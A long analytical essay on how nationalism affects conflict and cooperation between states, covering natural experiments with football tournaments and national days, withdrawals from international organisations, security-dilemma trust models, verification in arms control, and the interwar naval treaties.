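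Claims to territory and to kin abroad lead most directly to conflict, because a government can pursue them only against another state's interests. A December 2025 post on Cambridge University Press's blog, by scholars who traced European borders since the early 19th century on historical maps, reports that states whose dominant groups had kin abroad tended to expand, while ethnically divided states tended to break up. But kin across a border do not make conflict inevitable. Sweden wanted the Åland Islands, where almost everyone spoke Swedish, yet in 1921 it accepted a League of Nations decision to leave them with Finland. Whether a government presses such a claim depends on its politics and its chances of success.

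### A natural experiment with football

Schrock-Jacobson compiled data on the existence and type of nationalism in states from 1816 to 1997. She found that nationalism significantly raised the probability that a state would start a war, and that some types raised it more than others. Gruffydd-Jones objects that leaders may turn to nationalist rhetoric because they already expect a conflict. In that case, nationalism would precede war in the data even if it did not cause it.

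A better test would use a burst of nationalism unrelated to foreign policy. The political scientist Andrew Bertoli looked for one in football. Between 1958 and 2010, most countries had to qualify for the World Cup by finishing near the top of a table after a series of matches. In his example, Switzerland qualified with 15 points and Portugal missed out with 14. A single deflected shot could have reversed that result, so chance largely decides which country goes when the points are this close. Bertoli therefore compared countries just above the cutoff with countries just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the two groups were alike beforehand and differ afterwards, the most likely reason is that one group went to the World Cup.

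Bertoli's sample consists of 142 countries that qualified or failed by no more than two points. The same country can appear more than once, since the period covers 14 tournaments. The countries that qualified and those that failed were similar in their politics, economies, populations and previous levels of aggression. He measured aggression by the number of militarized interstate disputes each country started, which are recorded cases of one state explicitly threatening, displaying or using force against another. Researchers use these disputes because wars are too rare for most statistical tests.

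The countries that narrowly qualified started many more disputes after going to the World Cup, according to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017). Before the study was published, Bertoli reported that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the tournament had no effect. The disputes that qualifiers started over the next two years were also more serious. On a scale from 1 (a threat of force) to 20 (the start of a war), their median action scored 15, compared with 11 for the countries that missed out. Qualifiers sought to change the status quo in 72% of the disputes they started, compared with 54% for the other countries.

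The differences between countries support the idea that football was responsible. The increase in aggression came from countries where football is the favourite sport, while countries where it isn't, such as the United States, showed no apparent change. A general flaw in the comparison would probably have affected both groups. Bertoli also repeated the analysis with 78 countries that narrowly reached or missed regional championships such as the African Cup of Nations, and the qualifiers again became more aggressive.

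His evidence on countries that played each other at the World Cup is weaker. The number of such pairs with at least one dispute rose from nine before the tournament to 14 afterwards, which Dartmouth gives as a 56% increase. The numbers are small, and if each of those 23 cases had been equally likely to fall before or after the tournament, at least 14 would have fallen afterwards about one time in five. The total number of disputes rose more, from nine to 21, but a few pairs with many disputes could account for much of that total.

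Bertoli and George Yin also examined trade between countries that met in the group stage. Their estimates, reported in Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018), suggest that playing each other made a drop in trade 12% more likely, and 17% more likely where football was the most popular sport in both countries. Bertoli writes in *Politics on the Podium* that losing countries seem to have bought less from the countries that beat them. Resentful shoppers and importers could produce that effect without any government decision, so the trade result is better evidence of public feeling than of foreign policy.

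Surprising findings about the effects of sport do not always hold up. In the same article, Bertoli cites an American finding that a win for the local college football team about ten days before an election raised the incumbent's share of the vote by around three percentage points. The Journal of Politics paper *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* concludes that there is little compelling evidence for such effects. Nobody has shown that Bertoli's result is a false positive, and his second sample of 78 countries counts in its favour. But one researcher chose both samples, and World Cups are too infrequent to provide a large new sample.

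Even if the result is right, a surge of nationalism caused by sport differs from nationalist government. Gruffydd-Jones doubts that the result generalises, because a tournament most obviously leads to a dispute through fights between fans, riots and diplomatic complaints, and few other kinds of nationalism bring rival crowds together. The surge also fades quickly, and it changes the public mood while the same people stay in office, whereas the recent change in many countries has been in who governs.

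Close elections come closer to testing the effect of new leaders. In *Is There a War Party?* (2018), Bertoli, Allan Dafoe and Robert Trager compared countries where one candidate or the other narrowly won the presidency. According to a summary by IE University, where Bertoli works, electing right-wing candidates increased state aggression. Electing a candidate from a challenger party also made a country much more likely to start disputes, especially in the leader's first year. But right-wing is not the same as nationalist. Many right-wing presidents have supported free trade and alliances, and some nationalists, such as Argentina's Juan Perón, are hard to classify as left or right. A study with the same design that sorted candidates by nationalism would be the best available test of the first link.

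### Disputes after national days

Gruffydd-Jones used data from 1992 to 2010 to check whether militarized disputes were more likely to begin in the weeks after each country's main national day. National days bring flags, parades and memories of old wars, and they fall on the same date every year whether or not a government is heading for a conflict.

Disputes between states were about 28% more likely to begin in the 60 days after a national day than in the rest of the year. For revisionist states, those seeking to change the status quo, the increase was about 50%. Disputes did not become more common after public holidays with no national meaning, such as May Day or New Year's Day, and national days did not make armed conflict at home more likely, so crowds and days off work are unlikely to be the cause. There was also a clear rise, of about 34%, for states that took the first military action,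 while the rise for the others was not statistically significant. But the two estimates did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence that nationalism mainly affects the state that starts the dispute.

These percentages apply to a small base. Gruffydd-Jones puts the difference at about 0.174 extra disputes per country. If that is the total for all 19 years, as its size suggests, national days add roughly one dispute per century for the average country.

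Even that may overstate the effect, because national days could change when disputes begin without changing how many there are. A government that has decided to test a missile this year may pick a patriotic week for it. Gruffydd-Jones accepts that North Korea and Indonesia would probably have carried out some of the confrontational acts he describes anyway, but at another time. His comparison of the weeks after a national day with the rest of the same year cannot distinguish extra disputes from rescheduled ones.

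Ko (2018), in *Article Review 92*, raised a different statistical concern. The study treats each day in each country as a separate observation, more than a million in total, and Ko suggests that having so many makes a significant result easier to find. This objection does not invalidate the result, because the precision of such an estimate depends mainly on the number of disputes, which hardly changes if a researcher counts months instead of days.

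The two natural experiments produced conflicting results about which governments are most susceptible. Bertoli found a larger effect in non-democracies, which have a history of using sport to win support for aggressive policies. Gruffydd-Jones found the most consistent effect in established democracies, and took this as a sign that pressure from voters and activists matters as well as manipulation by leaders. Both explanations are plausible, but a researcher could have come up with either after seeing the result. Subgroups in studies of this size are small, so the difference may be noise.

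### When nationalism restrains

China and Japan have had some of the most intense nationalist anniversaries anywhere, but they have not had a serious military clash since 1945. Gruffydd-Jones examines Japanese prime minister Junichiro Koizumi's 2006 visit to the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours convicted war criminals among the war dead, and the 2012 dispute over the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. Ko points out that both episodes ended in diplomatic protests. In 2012 Chinese anger peaked around the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria, and the Chinese government responded by cutting coverage of the dispute, publicising the economic harm and dispersing protesters. Ko concludes that leaders without hostile intentions can often manage nationalist feeling.

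Ko has since argued in a book, *Popular Nationalism and War*, that popular nationalism can restrain leaders as well as push them toward conflict, because a public that punishes humiliation makes fighting riskier for a leader who might lose. This would make nationalism most dangerous where a strong state faces a weak one. Nationalism is less of a restraint once a crisis has begun, because the same fear of humiliation makes it harder for leaders to back down.

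A state's conduct abroad also depends on the content of its nationalism. In *Nationalisms in International Politics* (2022), Kathleen Powers distinguishes nationalism based on unity, in which members are expected to stand together, from nationalism based on equality, in which they are expected to treat each other fairly. Her experiments and survey data link unity to support for military force and equality to more cooperative attitudes. She measured individuals' attitudes, and governments may act differently. A government can also change the content of national identity within a generation or two. Ko counted references to "national humiliation" in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, during the summer months that contain the main war anniversaries. She found one in 1960 and 48 in 2015.

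Football provides the best-known evidence that national feeling can bring peace at home. *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2018) compared Africans interviewed just before their national team won an important match with compatriots interviewed just after. The published version (2020) reports that people interviewed after a win were 37% less likely to identify primarily with their ethnic group and 30% more likely to trust other ethnicities. Countries that barely qualified for the African Cup of Nations had 9% fewer episodes of civil conflict in the following months than countries that barely failed to qualify.

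The evidence for the result on trust is stronger than the evidence for the result on violence. Delpeyrou and Simone Bertoli (2024) repeated the conflict analysis and counted 41 errors in a sample of 109 cases. Once they removed these, the evidence became substantially weaker, and several versions of the test showed no significant effect. Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) replied that most of the supposed errors were different and better choices about whom to compare. The criticism also prompted them to publish a *Correction* to their data, and they reported very similar results. With about a hundred cases, an effect as small as 9% can appear or disappear depending on which reasonable choices researchers make.

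The African findings are compatible with Andrew Bertoli's. A shared victory can make people both kinder to compatriots and harsher towards foreigners, and Campante told Quartz that this kind of nationalism may lead to xenophobia and conflict with other countries. Peace within a country is valuable, but it does little to reduce the danger of war between nuclear powers.

Nationalism's long-run record is also mixed. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, the number of wars between states fell in the 19th and 20th centuries, the era of nationalism. But Cederman, Warren and Sornette, in *Testing Clausewitz* (2011), studied battle deaths over five centuries and found that wars became systematically more severe after a shift between about 1770 and 1810. They attribute this to mass nationalism after the French Revolution, which let states mobilise whole populations. Conscription and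 stronger bureaucracies arrived at about the same time, so how much nationalism itself contributed is uncertain. Fewer but more severe wars are not clearly an improvement for anyone concerned with catastrophe.

### The hawk's advantage

Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, went to Beijing in 1972. Menachem Begin, a nationalist who had opposed giving up land, returned the Sinai to Egypt under the 1979 peace treaty. These cases suggest that hawks can make peace more easily than doves, because nobody suspects them of weakness.

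In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test whether hawks have an advantage at home when they make conciliatory moves towards a rival. Respondents judged hypothetical leaders, and hawks did have an advantage. Respondents had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they saw a hawk who did so as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the effort succeeded or failed.

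This makes it easier for a hawk to make peace, but it doesn't make him want to. A leader who regards equal terms as a humiliation will not offer them. The finding is also about voters at home, and a foreign government that has listened to a hawk for years may doubt his offer. The study of close elections suggests that, on average, right-wing presidents make their countries more aggressive, so the famous reconciliations are probably exceptions. They still matter, because a single agreement between major rivals can outweigh many small disputes.

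### Leaving international organisations

Nationalism could also damage cooperation without any threat of force, if nationalist governments leave the institutions that make cooperation possible, as Britain left the European Union. A state can leave without becoming hostile, though, since Britain went on to work closely with EU members to arm Ukraine and signed a security and defence partnership with the EU in 2025.

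In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas tested whether nationalism drives states to leave intergovernmental organisations. Their data on 493 organisations since 1945 include about 200 withdrawals, roughly three a year. Nationalism was not the key driver. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, when other states had already left, and when the organisation's members had become less democratic.

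The study is strong evidence against blaming nationalism for every exit, but it may understate nationalism's influence. A nationalist government can cause its country's preferences to diverge from those of its partners, so a statistical model that holds divergence constant removes part of nationalism's effect. The study also appeared before the largest set of withdrawals on record.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations system. The memorandum followed a review he had ordered in February 2025. The list included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN Population Fund and the International Law Commission. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which took effect later that month, was separate.

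The administration said these bodies worked against American interests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described them variously as redundant, badly run, wasteful, captured by actors with agendas opposed to America's, or a threat to its sovereignty. Any government might complain about waste, and the complaint is easy to believe of some bodies on the list, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The complaint about sovereignty is closer to nationalism, because it is an objection to outside constraint as such. Mistrust of a rival played little visible part. Many of the bodies consist largely of American allies, including a centre in Helsinki that helps European and NATO countries counter sabotage and disinformation. Here nationalism seems to have weakened cooperation without first making states mistrust each other.

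The memorandum's 66 entries equal about a third of all the withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted since 1945, but this comparison exaggerates the scale of the withdrawal. Several entries, such as UN Water and UN Oceans, coordinate UN agencies, and states do not join or leave them in the usual sense. For the UN entities, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

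Most of the list concerns climate, development and human rights, and it leaves out the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. A few entries concern weapons more directly. The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects governments' reports of their trade in tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, so that a build-up does not take neighbours by surprise. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine was set up to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Analysts can find most American arms exports in other public records, so the greater loss to the register is to its authority, because other exporters now have an excuse to stop reporting.

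States have imitated each other in this way before. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 1984, complaining of politicisation and mismanagement, and Britain and Singapore followed a year later. All three returned after the agency had made reforms, which supports the view that leaving can be a way to bargain. The United States has since left and rejoined a second time, and in 2025 it announced another departure. Partners that have watched this cycle have reason to rely on an American commitment only while the president who made it remains in office.

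## How mistrust produces arms races, and what can replace trust

Two governments that both want peace can still end up in an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained this through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A family can put bars on its windows without endangering its neighbors, but few military precautions are so harmless. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its sea lanes, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies.

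An arms race can begin with a government that wants only to keep what it has. No higher authority will protect it, so it buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the weapons are for, and even if the present leaders are peaceful, their successors may not be, so the neighbour buys weapons too. The first government knows it never meant to attack, so it concludes that the neighbour had no innocent reason to arm, and it buys more.

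Jervis thought governments often made the security dilemma worse by failing to see how they looked to others. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told American senators that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." He assumed that American innocence was so obvious that Soviet alarm could only be a sign of guilt. But governments can also be too quick to assume that a rival is acting out of fear. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed needless suspicion had caused the First World War.

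### Offence and defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state can defend itself with weapons that are of little use for attack.

The relative cost of attack and defence determines whether an arms race slows down or speeds up. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival adds by spending 50 cents. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first then adds $25 million, and the increases shrink until they total about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50, the same $100 million leads to $150 million, then $225 million, and the increases keep growing. An advantage for the attacker also makes crises more dangerous, because a government that thinks war is likely will want to strike first.

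If weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning when a neighbour prepares for aggression. They can also agree to ban the weapons that are most useful for attack. Few measures are as clearly defensive as Russia's railway gauge, which was wider than its neighbours' and made it harder to supply an army invading in either direction. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

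Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm, and may strike first, just as aggressors do | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be fairly secure |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can avoid threatening others, but aggression may succeed | The safest case. Aggressors reveal themselves and have little chance of success |

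Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right. Europe before 1914 was close to the top left, but only because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. They expected whoever moved first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if they had known this, they would have been in the safest case, with no reason to hurry in the crisis of July 1914. Misjudging technology can therefore do as much damage as misjudging a rival's intentions.

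### How much trust restraint requires

Andrew Kydd later modeled the dilemma mathematically, and a simple game like his shows how much trust a state needs. Two states each choose between arming and restraint. A state receives 3 if both show restraint, 2 if it arms alone, 1 if both arm, and *s*, which is less than 1, if it shows restraint while the other arms. A state with these payoffs has no wish for conquest, because it prefers mutual restraint to being the only one armed.

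Let *p* be the probability, in this state's judgement, that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) on average, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Restraint pays when

*p* ≥ (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

If *s* is 0, restraint makes sense only if the state thinks the probability that its rival will also show restraint is at least one half. If being caught unarmed would be ruinous, so that *s* is −2, the probability must be at least three quarters. If being caught unarmed would be only slightly worse than an arms race, with *s* at 0.8, one sixth is enough. Mistrust therefore matters most where being caught unarmed could destroy the state. A secure defence or an inspection system that gives early warning of cheating raises *s*, so either can make restraint sensible even if the state trusts its rival no more than before.

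The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about this number. In Jervis's account, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. Two officials with the same view of Moscow's intentions could therefore have disagreed about the programme.

A state may arm even if it believes the other is peaceful, because peaceful states also arm out of fear. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a more general version of the game, in which each state may be normal or a "bad" type that always arms. If either side's mistrust is high enough, both arm. Suppose *s* is −2 and India is 90% sure that Pakistan is normal, but Pakistan is only 70% sure about India. Pakistan would only hold back if it were at least 75% sure, so it arms.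 India knows this and arms as well, although it trusts Pakistan. Even if both states trust each other enough, they may still arm because each expects the other to.

Kydd concluded from his models that probably only a small share of conflicts are tragic spirals, in which both states want only security. In most conflicts, he argues, at least one side wants more than that, and its rival is right to mistrust it. If he is right, better communication would prevent fewer arms races than many people hope. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where states deal with each other repeatedly and one can misread the other's actions without the other knowing, such spirals can be common even when misreadings are very rare. A government whose peaceful act looked hostile will see the retaliation as unprovoked and respond in kind.

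Their contemporary example is Taiwan. At a conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that US policy had not changed and that China's had, and his Chinese counterpart said the reverse. Both governments may have been sincere. If so, a channel for officials to explain what they had seen would help more than another declaration of good intentions.

All of this assumes that states weigh consequences rationally. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, calls that assumption "clearly false", though he thinks it may be close enough in some contexts. The game is best used to identify which beliefs and payoffs matter, and its thresholds are only illustrations.

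### Where nationalism enters the game

Nationalism can lower *p*. If a government's leaders praise conquest or deny that a neighbour is a real nation, the neighbour will think that government less likely to show restraint. The nationalist government's own *p* may fall too, since people who regard foreigners as treacherous expect to be cheated. In both cases the states may still want mutual restraint, and evidence of good intentions could restore that restraint.

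A change in what the government wants is harder to deal with. If a nationalist government values being the only one armed at 4 instead of 2, it will arm whatever it expects its rival to do, and reassurance won't help. A less extreme government might find it humiliating to be caught unarmed. If that lowers *s* from 0 to −2, the probability of the rival staying unarmed that it needs before it will do the same rises from one half to three quarters, even though the military danger hasn't changed. Jervis quotes a French diplomat who wrote in 1930 that security included the world's respect for a nation and everything else that made up its "grandeur", which two states can hardly both have if they define security this way.

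Nationalism can also lead voters to punish their government for any concession. If a government that shows restraint therefore loses *c* points, whatever its rival does, the threshold becomes (1 − *s* + *c*)/(2 − *s*). With *s* at 0, a loss of half a point raises the threshold from one half to three quarters, and a loss of more than one point rules out restraint even when the government is certain that its rival will reciprocate. A hawkish leader whom voters trust on defence would lose less.

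Nationalism can raise *s* as well as lower it. People attached to their country fight harder against an invader, as Jervis noted, so a state with strong national feeling may lose less by showing restraint. This probably matters most for land wars, but it does little for a country that fears a nuclear strike.

### How governments build trust

Because any government can claim to be peaceful, Kydd argues that trust comes from costly signals, acts that a state with aggressive aims would be unwilling to perform. Such an act has to hurt an aggressor more than a peaceful state. Suppose a gesture would persuade a rival to show restraint. A state that wants only security would gain 2 points, moving from mutual arming (worth 1) to mutual restraint (worth 3). An expansionist state would gain 3 points, because it would exploit the rival's restraint to become the only one armed (worth 4). If the gesture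 set both back equally, the expansionist would have more reason to make it. Giving up bridging equipment and forward tank divisions is more convincing, because a state that never intended to invade will hardly miss them.

Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals in the late 1980s eventually convinced even suspicious Western observers. But such gestures may be possible only in unusual conditions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. When defence is much easier, everyone buys defensive weapons, so a peaceful state looks like any other and has to make very large concessions to stand out. In Jervis's safest case, states therefore find it hard to learn a rival's motives, although they also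 have less need to know them.

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual method called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites a response. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but remains open to trying again. Each concession leaves the first side able to retaliate.

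In the trust game, Osgood's method makes each decision less dangerous. A state that would have to be three-quarters sure of the other side to disarm all at once might need to be only one-sixth sure to withdraw a few battalions. Jervis made a similar point about dividing a large bargain into small ones. Each side then loses little if the other cheats, and a state that cheats gives up a long series of later benefits. But an expansionist state can easily imitate a concession small enough to be safe. A patient aggressor could cooperate for years and cheat only when the stakes were high. Small steps are a good way to start, but eventually one side has to risk something that matters.

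Nicholas Wheeler, in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), argues that leaders may misread even costly signals until they know each other personally. Face-to-face meetings can create a bond that makes a leader willing to interpret an ambiguous act generously, as happened between Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev. But such a bond does not commit the leaders' armies or successors. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and within months India was fighting Pakistani forces that had crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir. Sharif has claimed that his generals did not tell him about the operation.

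### The realist objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the lack of any authority above states, doubt that any of these methods can work for long. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) call the idea that prudent states should not trust each other an "intuitive golden rule" of international relations. The political scientist John Mearsheimer holds the most uncompromising version of this view. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote his assumptions that states can never be certain of each other's intentions and that they put survival first. He concludes that states will fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get.

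This argument is stronger over longer periods. A major weapon takes years to build, so a government has to judge what its rival will want in a decade as well as what it wants now. Suppose it is 95% confident that peaceful intentions will last through any given year. Its confidence that they will last ten years is only about 60%, below the three quarters it needs when exposure would be ruinous. A personal bond between leaders or a brave concession may raise the estimate for this year, but it is weak evidence about the next government. A rival's factories and bases change more slowly than its intentions, and satellites can photograph them.

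Mearsheimer's conclusion goes further than his premise supports, though. Governments are more uncertain about some states' intentions than others', and they act accordingly. Britain has several times as many nuclear warheads as North Korea, but Washington builds missile defences with North Korea in mind. Jervis observed that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. A realist can reply that they had a common enemy, but seeing Germany as the enemy required a judgement about its intentions.

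The two camps also share some ground. Acemoglu and Wolitzky interpret the tragedy in Mearsheimer's account as mistrust driving states that would prefer peace into conflict, which is the mechanism Jervis also described. The camps disagree mainly about whether governments can do anything about it.

Some opponents of arms control believe instead that a rival's intentions are clear and hostile. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the status quo while China and Russia want to overturn it. If he is right about their aims, mistrust is justified and trying to reassure them would be dangerous. But a state may want to overturn parts of the existing order while still wanting to avoid a ruinous arms race. The United States and the Soviet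 Union disagreed about the future of the world throughout the Cold War, yet they signed several agreements limiting their weapons. Trachtenberg also assumes that American aims are plainly defensive, much as Acheson did in 1949.

### Verification in place of trust

A different objection is that trust is unnecessary if each side can see what the other is doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that with enough monitoring, a state would detect a rival's cheating at once and respond, so it would not matter whether the rival had aggressive aims. They ask why states so seldom make arms control agreements when arming is so expensive.

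Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period a secret programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Success would give the cheating state a gain of *G*, and detection or success would cost it the reward for keeping the agreement, which can be at most *S*. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, an agreement can hold if

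(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

Suppose *k* is 1, *G* is 50 and *S* is 10. If the programme has a 10% chance of success per period, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is at least one in three. If a more skilled state has a 20% chance of success, the chance of detection must be at least about 88%. This is why a country with advanced nuclear technology needs closer inspection than a beginner.

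Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information. When they don't, the state that might arm has to let inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main obstacle to an agreement. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, or discover that its other weapons don't work. The monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would prefer to attack or arm. When no level of access satisfies both requirements, no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat.

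Mistrust undermined weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. American suspicion was partly justified, because Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

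The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and countries than for others. Warships are large and look nothing like civilian vessels, whereas cyber weapons are easy to hide. Verifying a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires inspecting a few large plants, but verifying a ban on assembling the bombs might require access to many military bases. Secretive states have more to lose from admitting inspectors than states with a free press. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones.

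Verification lets the inspecting state do without trust, but the inspected state still has to believe that the other side will not exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a matter of incentives, since the inspecting state in their model attacks whenever it would gain by doing so. Real governments also differ in how willing they are to attack, and Iraq might have opened more sites to inspectors from a country that was not trying to remove its leader. Nationalism can also lead a government to refuse foreign inspectors as an insult to its sovereignty even when it has no secrets to protect, a possibility the model omits.

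States also fail to reach agreements because each holds out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on the American strategist Thomas Schelling to describe how states that would all benefit from a deal still compete for the larger share. Governments that do negotiate may be seeking an advantage. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served several aims at once.

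### What each account predicts

If trust determines whether states agree to limit arms, agreements should follow improvements in relations. A new leader or a convincing gesture should slow an arms race before either side has cut its arsenal. We should also see governments start by limiting the weapons they fear most, because those weapons make mistrust dangerous.

Realists expect states to arm according to what their rivals are able to do. They predict that a friendlier leader in Moscow or Beijing would make little difference to American military plans until Russian or Chinese forces shrank. They also expect an agreement to break down when the balance of power shifts, even if the leaders still get on well.

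Coe and Vaynman's theory makes predictions that the other two do not. Bitter enemies should be able to limit weapons that satellites or spies can count, while much friendlier states should fail to limit weapons that only intrusive inspections could find. Better surveillance should produce new agreements without any change in how the two governments regard each other. The theory also implies that refusing inspection is weak evidence of cheating, because a state that has kept its promises may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

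## Cooperation between rivals during past arms races

Governments that deeply mistrusted each other have limited their weapons many times, which counts against the idea that trust has to come first. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her broad definition includes both the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany, and bargains that both sides were free to refuse. The bargains matter more for the argument about nationalism and trust, and the first major one of the 20th century limited battleships.

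### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building warships they could hardly afford. Naval spending took nearly a third of Japan's national budget. American officers had a plan for war with Japan, and the Japanese navy had treated the United States as its most likely enemy since 1907. That November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, including many still under construction.

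Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of these types could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. This partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet, because it left the American navy without strong bases near Japan. The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it then or later with two years' notice.

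The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 British Admiralty paper that called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Battleships took years to build, in yards that spies and reporters could watch. The Admiralty expected to miss small excesses in tonnage, and it did. Several Japanese heavy cruisers were about a tenth over their limit.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. Conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and factories could switch from airliners to bombers, which made compliance hard to verify. Allied supervisors in Germany after the First World War had shown that intrusive inspection could solve this problem, and France wanted it in any wider agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run so low that inspections would have given France reason to doubt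 the British promise to defend it. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits the view that verification can substitute for trust. During the conference, American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% of the American tonnage, although its delegates were demanding 70%. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held out for 60%.

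That ratio gave Japanese nationalists a grievance anyone could understand. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted it because American industry could outbuild Japan's in an open race. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), considered anything below 70% dangerous and inequality insulting. The other powers made one concession to national pride by letting Japan keep the battleship *Mutsu*, for which schoolchildren had helped raise money. But in 1924 the American Congress barred immigration from Japan, which offended Japanese of every political opinion and embarrassed those who had argued for working with Washington.

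In April 1930 the three main naval powers signed a second treaty in London, which extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage across these classes and equality in submarines. Japan's limit in heavy cruisers was only 60%, but the United States agreed to build its own slowly enough that Japan would keep about 70% in practice until 1936.

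Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, still opposed the treaty, and opposition politicians accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. Hamaguchi, who had won a large majority in February, secured ratification in October. In November an ultranationalist shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers whose grievances included the treaty murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The navy then retired the leading admirals who had supported the limits. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference when the other powers refused it equality.

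The best evidence that nationalism undid the naval treaties is that leaving them made Japan weaker. In 1940 Congress ordered an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944, whereas the treaty would have kept it at 60% or more. Katō Tomosaburō had argued in 1922 that Japan would be weaker without a treaty. The expected decline became an argument for attacking soon.

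A realist can fairly answer that Japan's interests had changed. After its army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan wanted an empire in China, which the United States opposed and which required a bigger navy. The Depression had also discredited the politicians who favoured trade and cooperation. But the decision to pursue an empire was itself partly nationalist, and the officers who took it to extremes did not represent the voters who had elected Hamaguchi.

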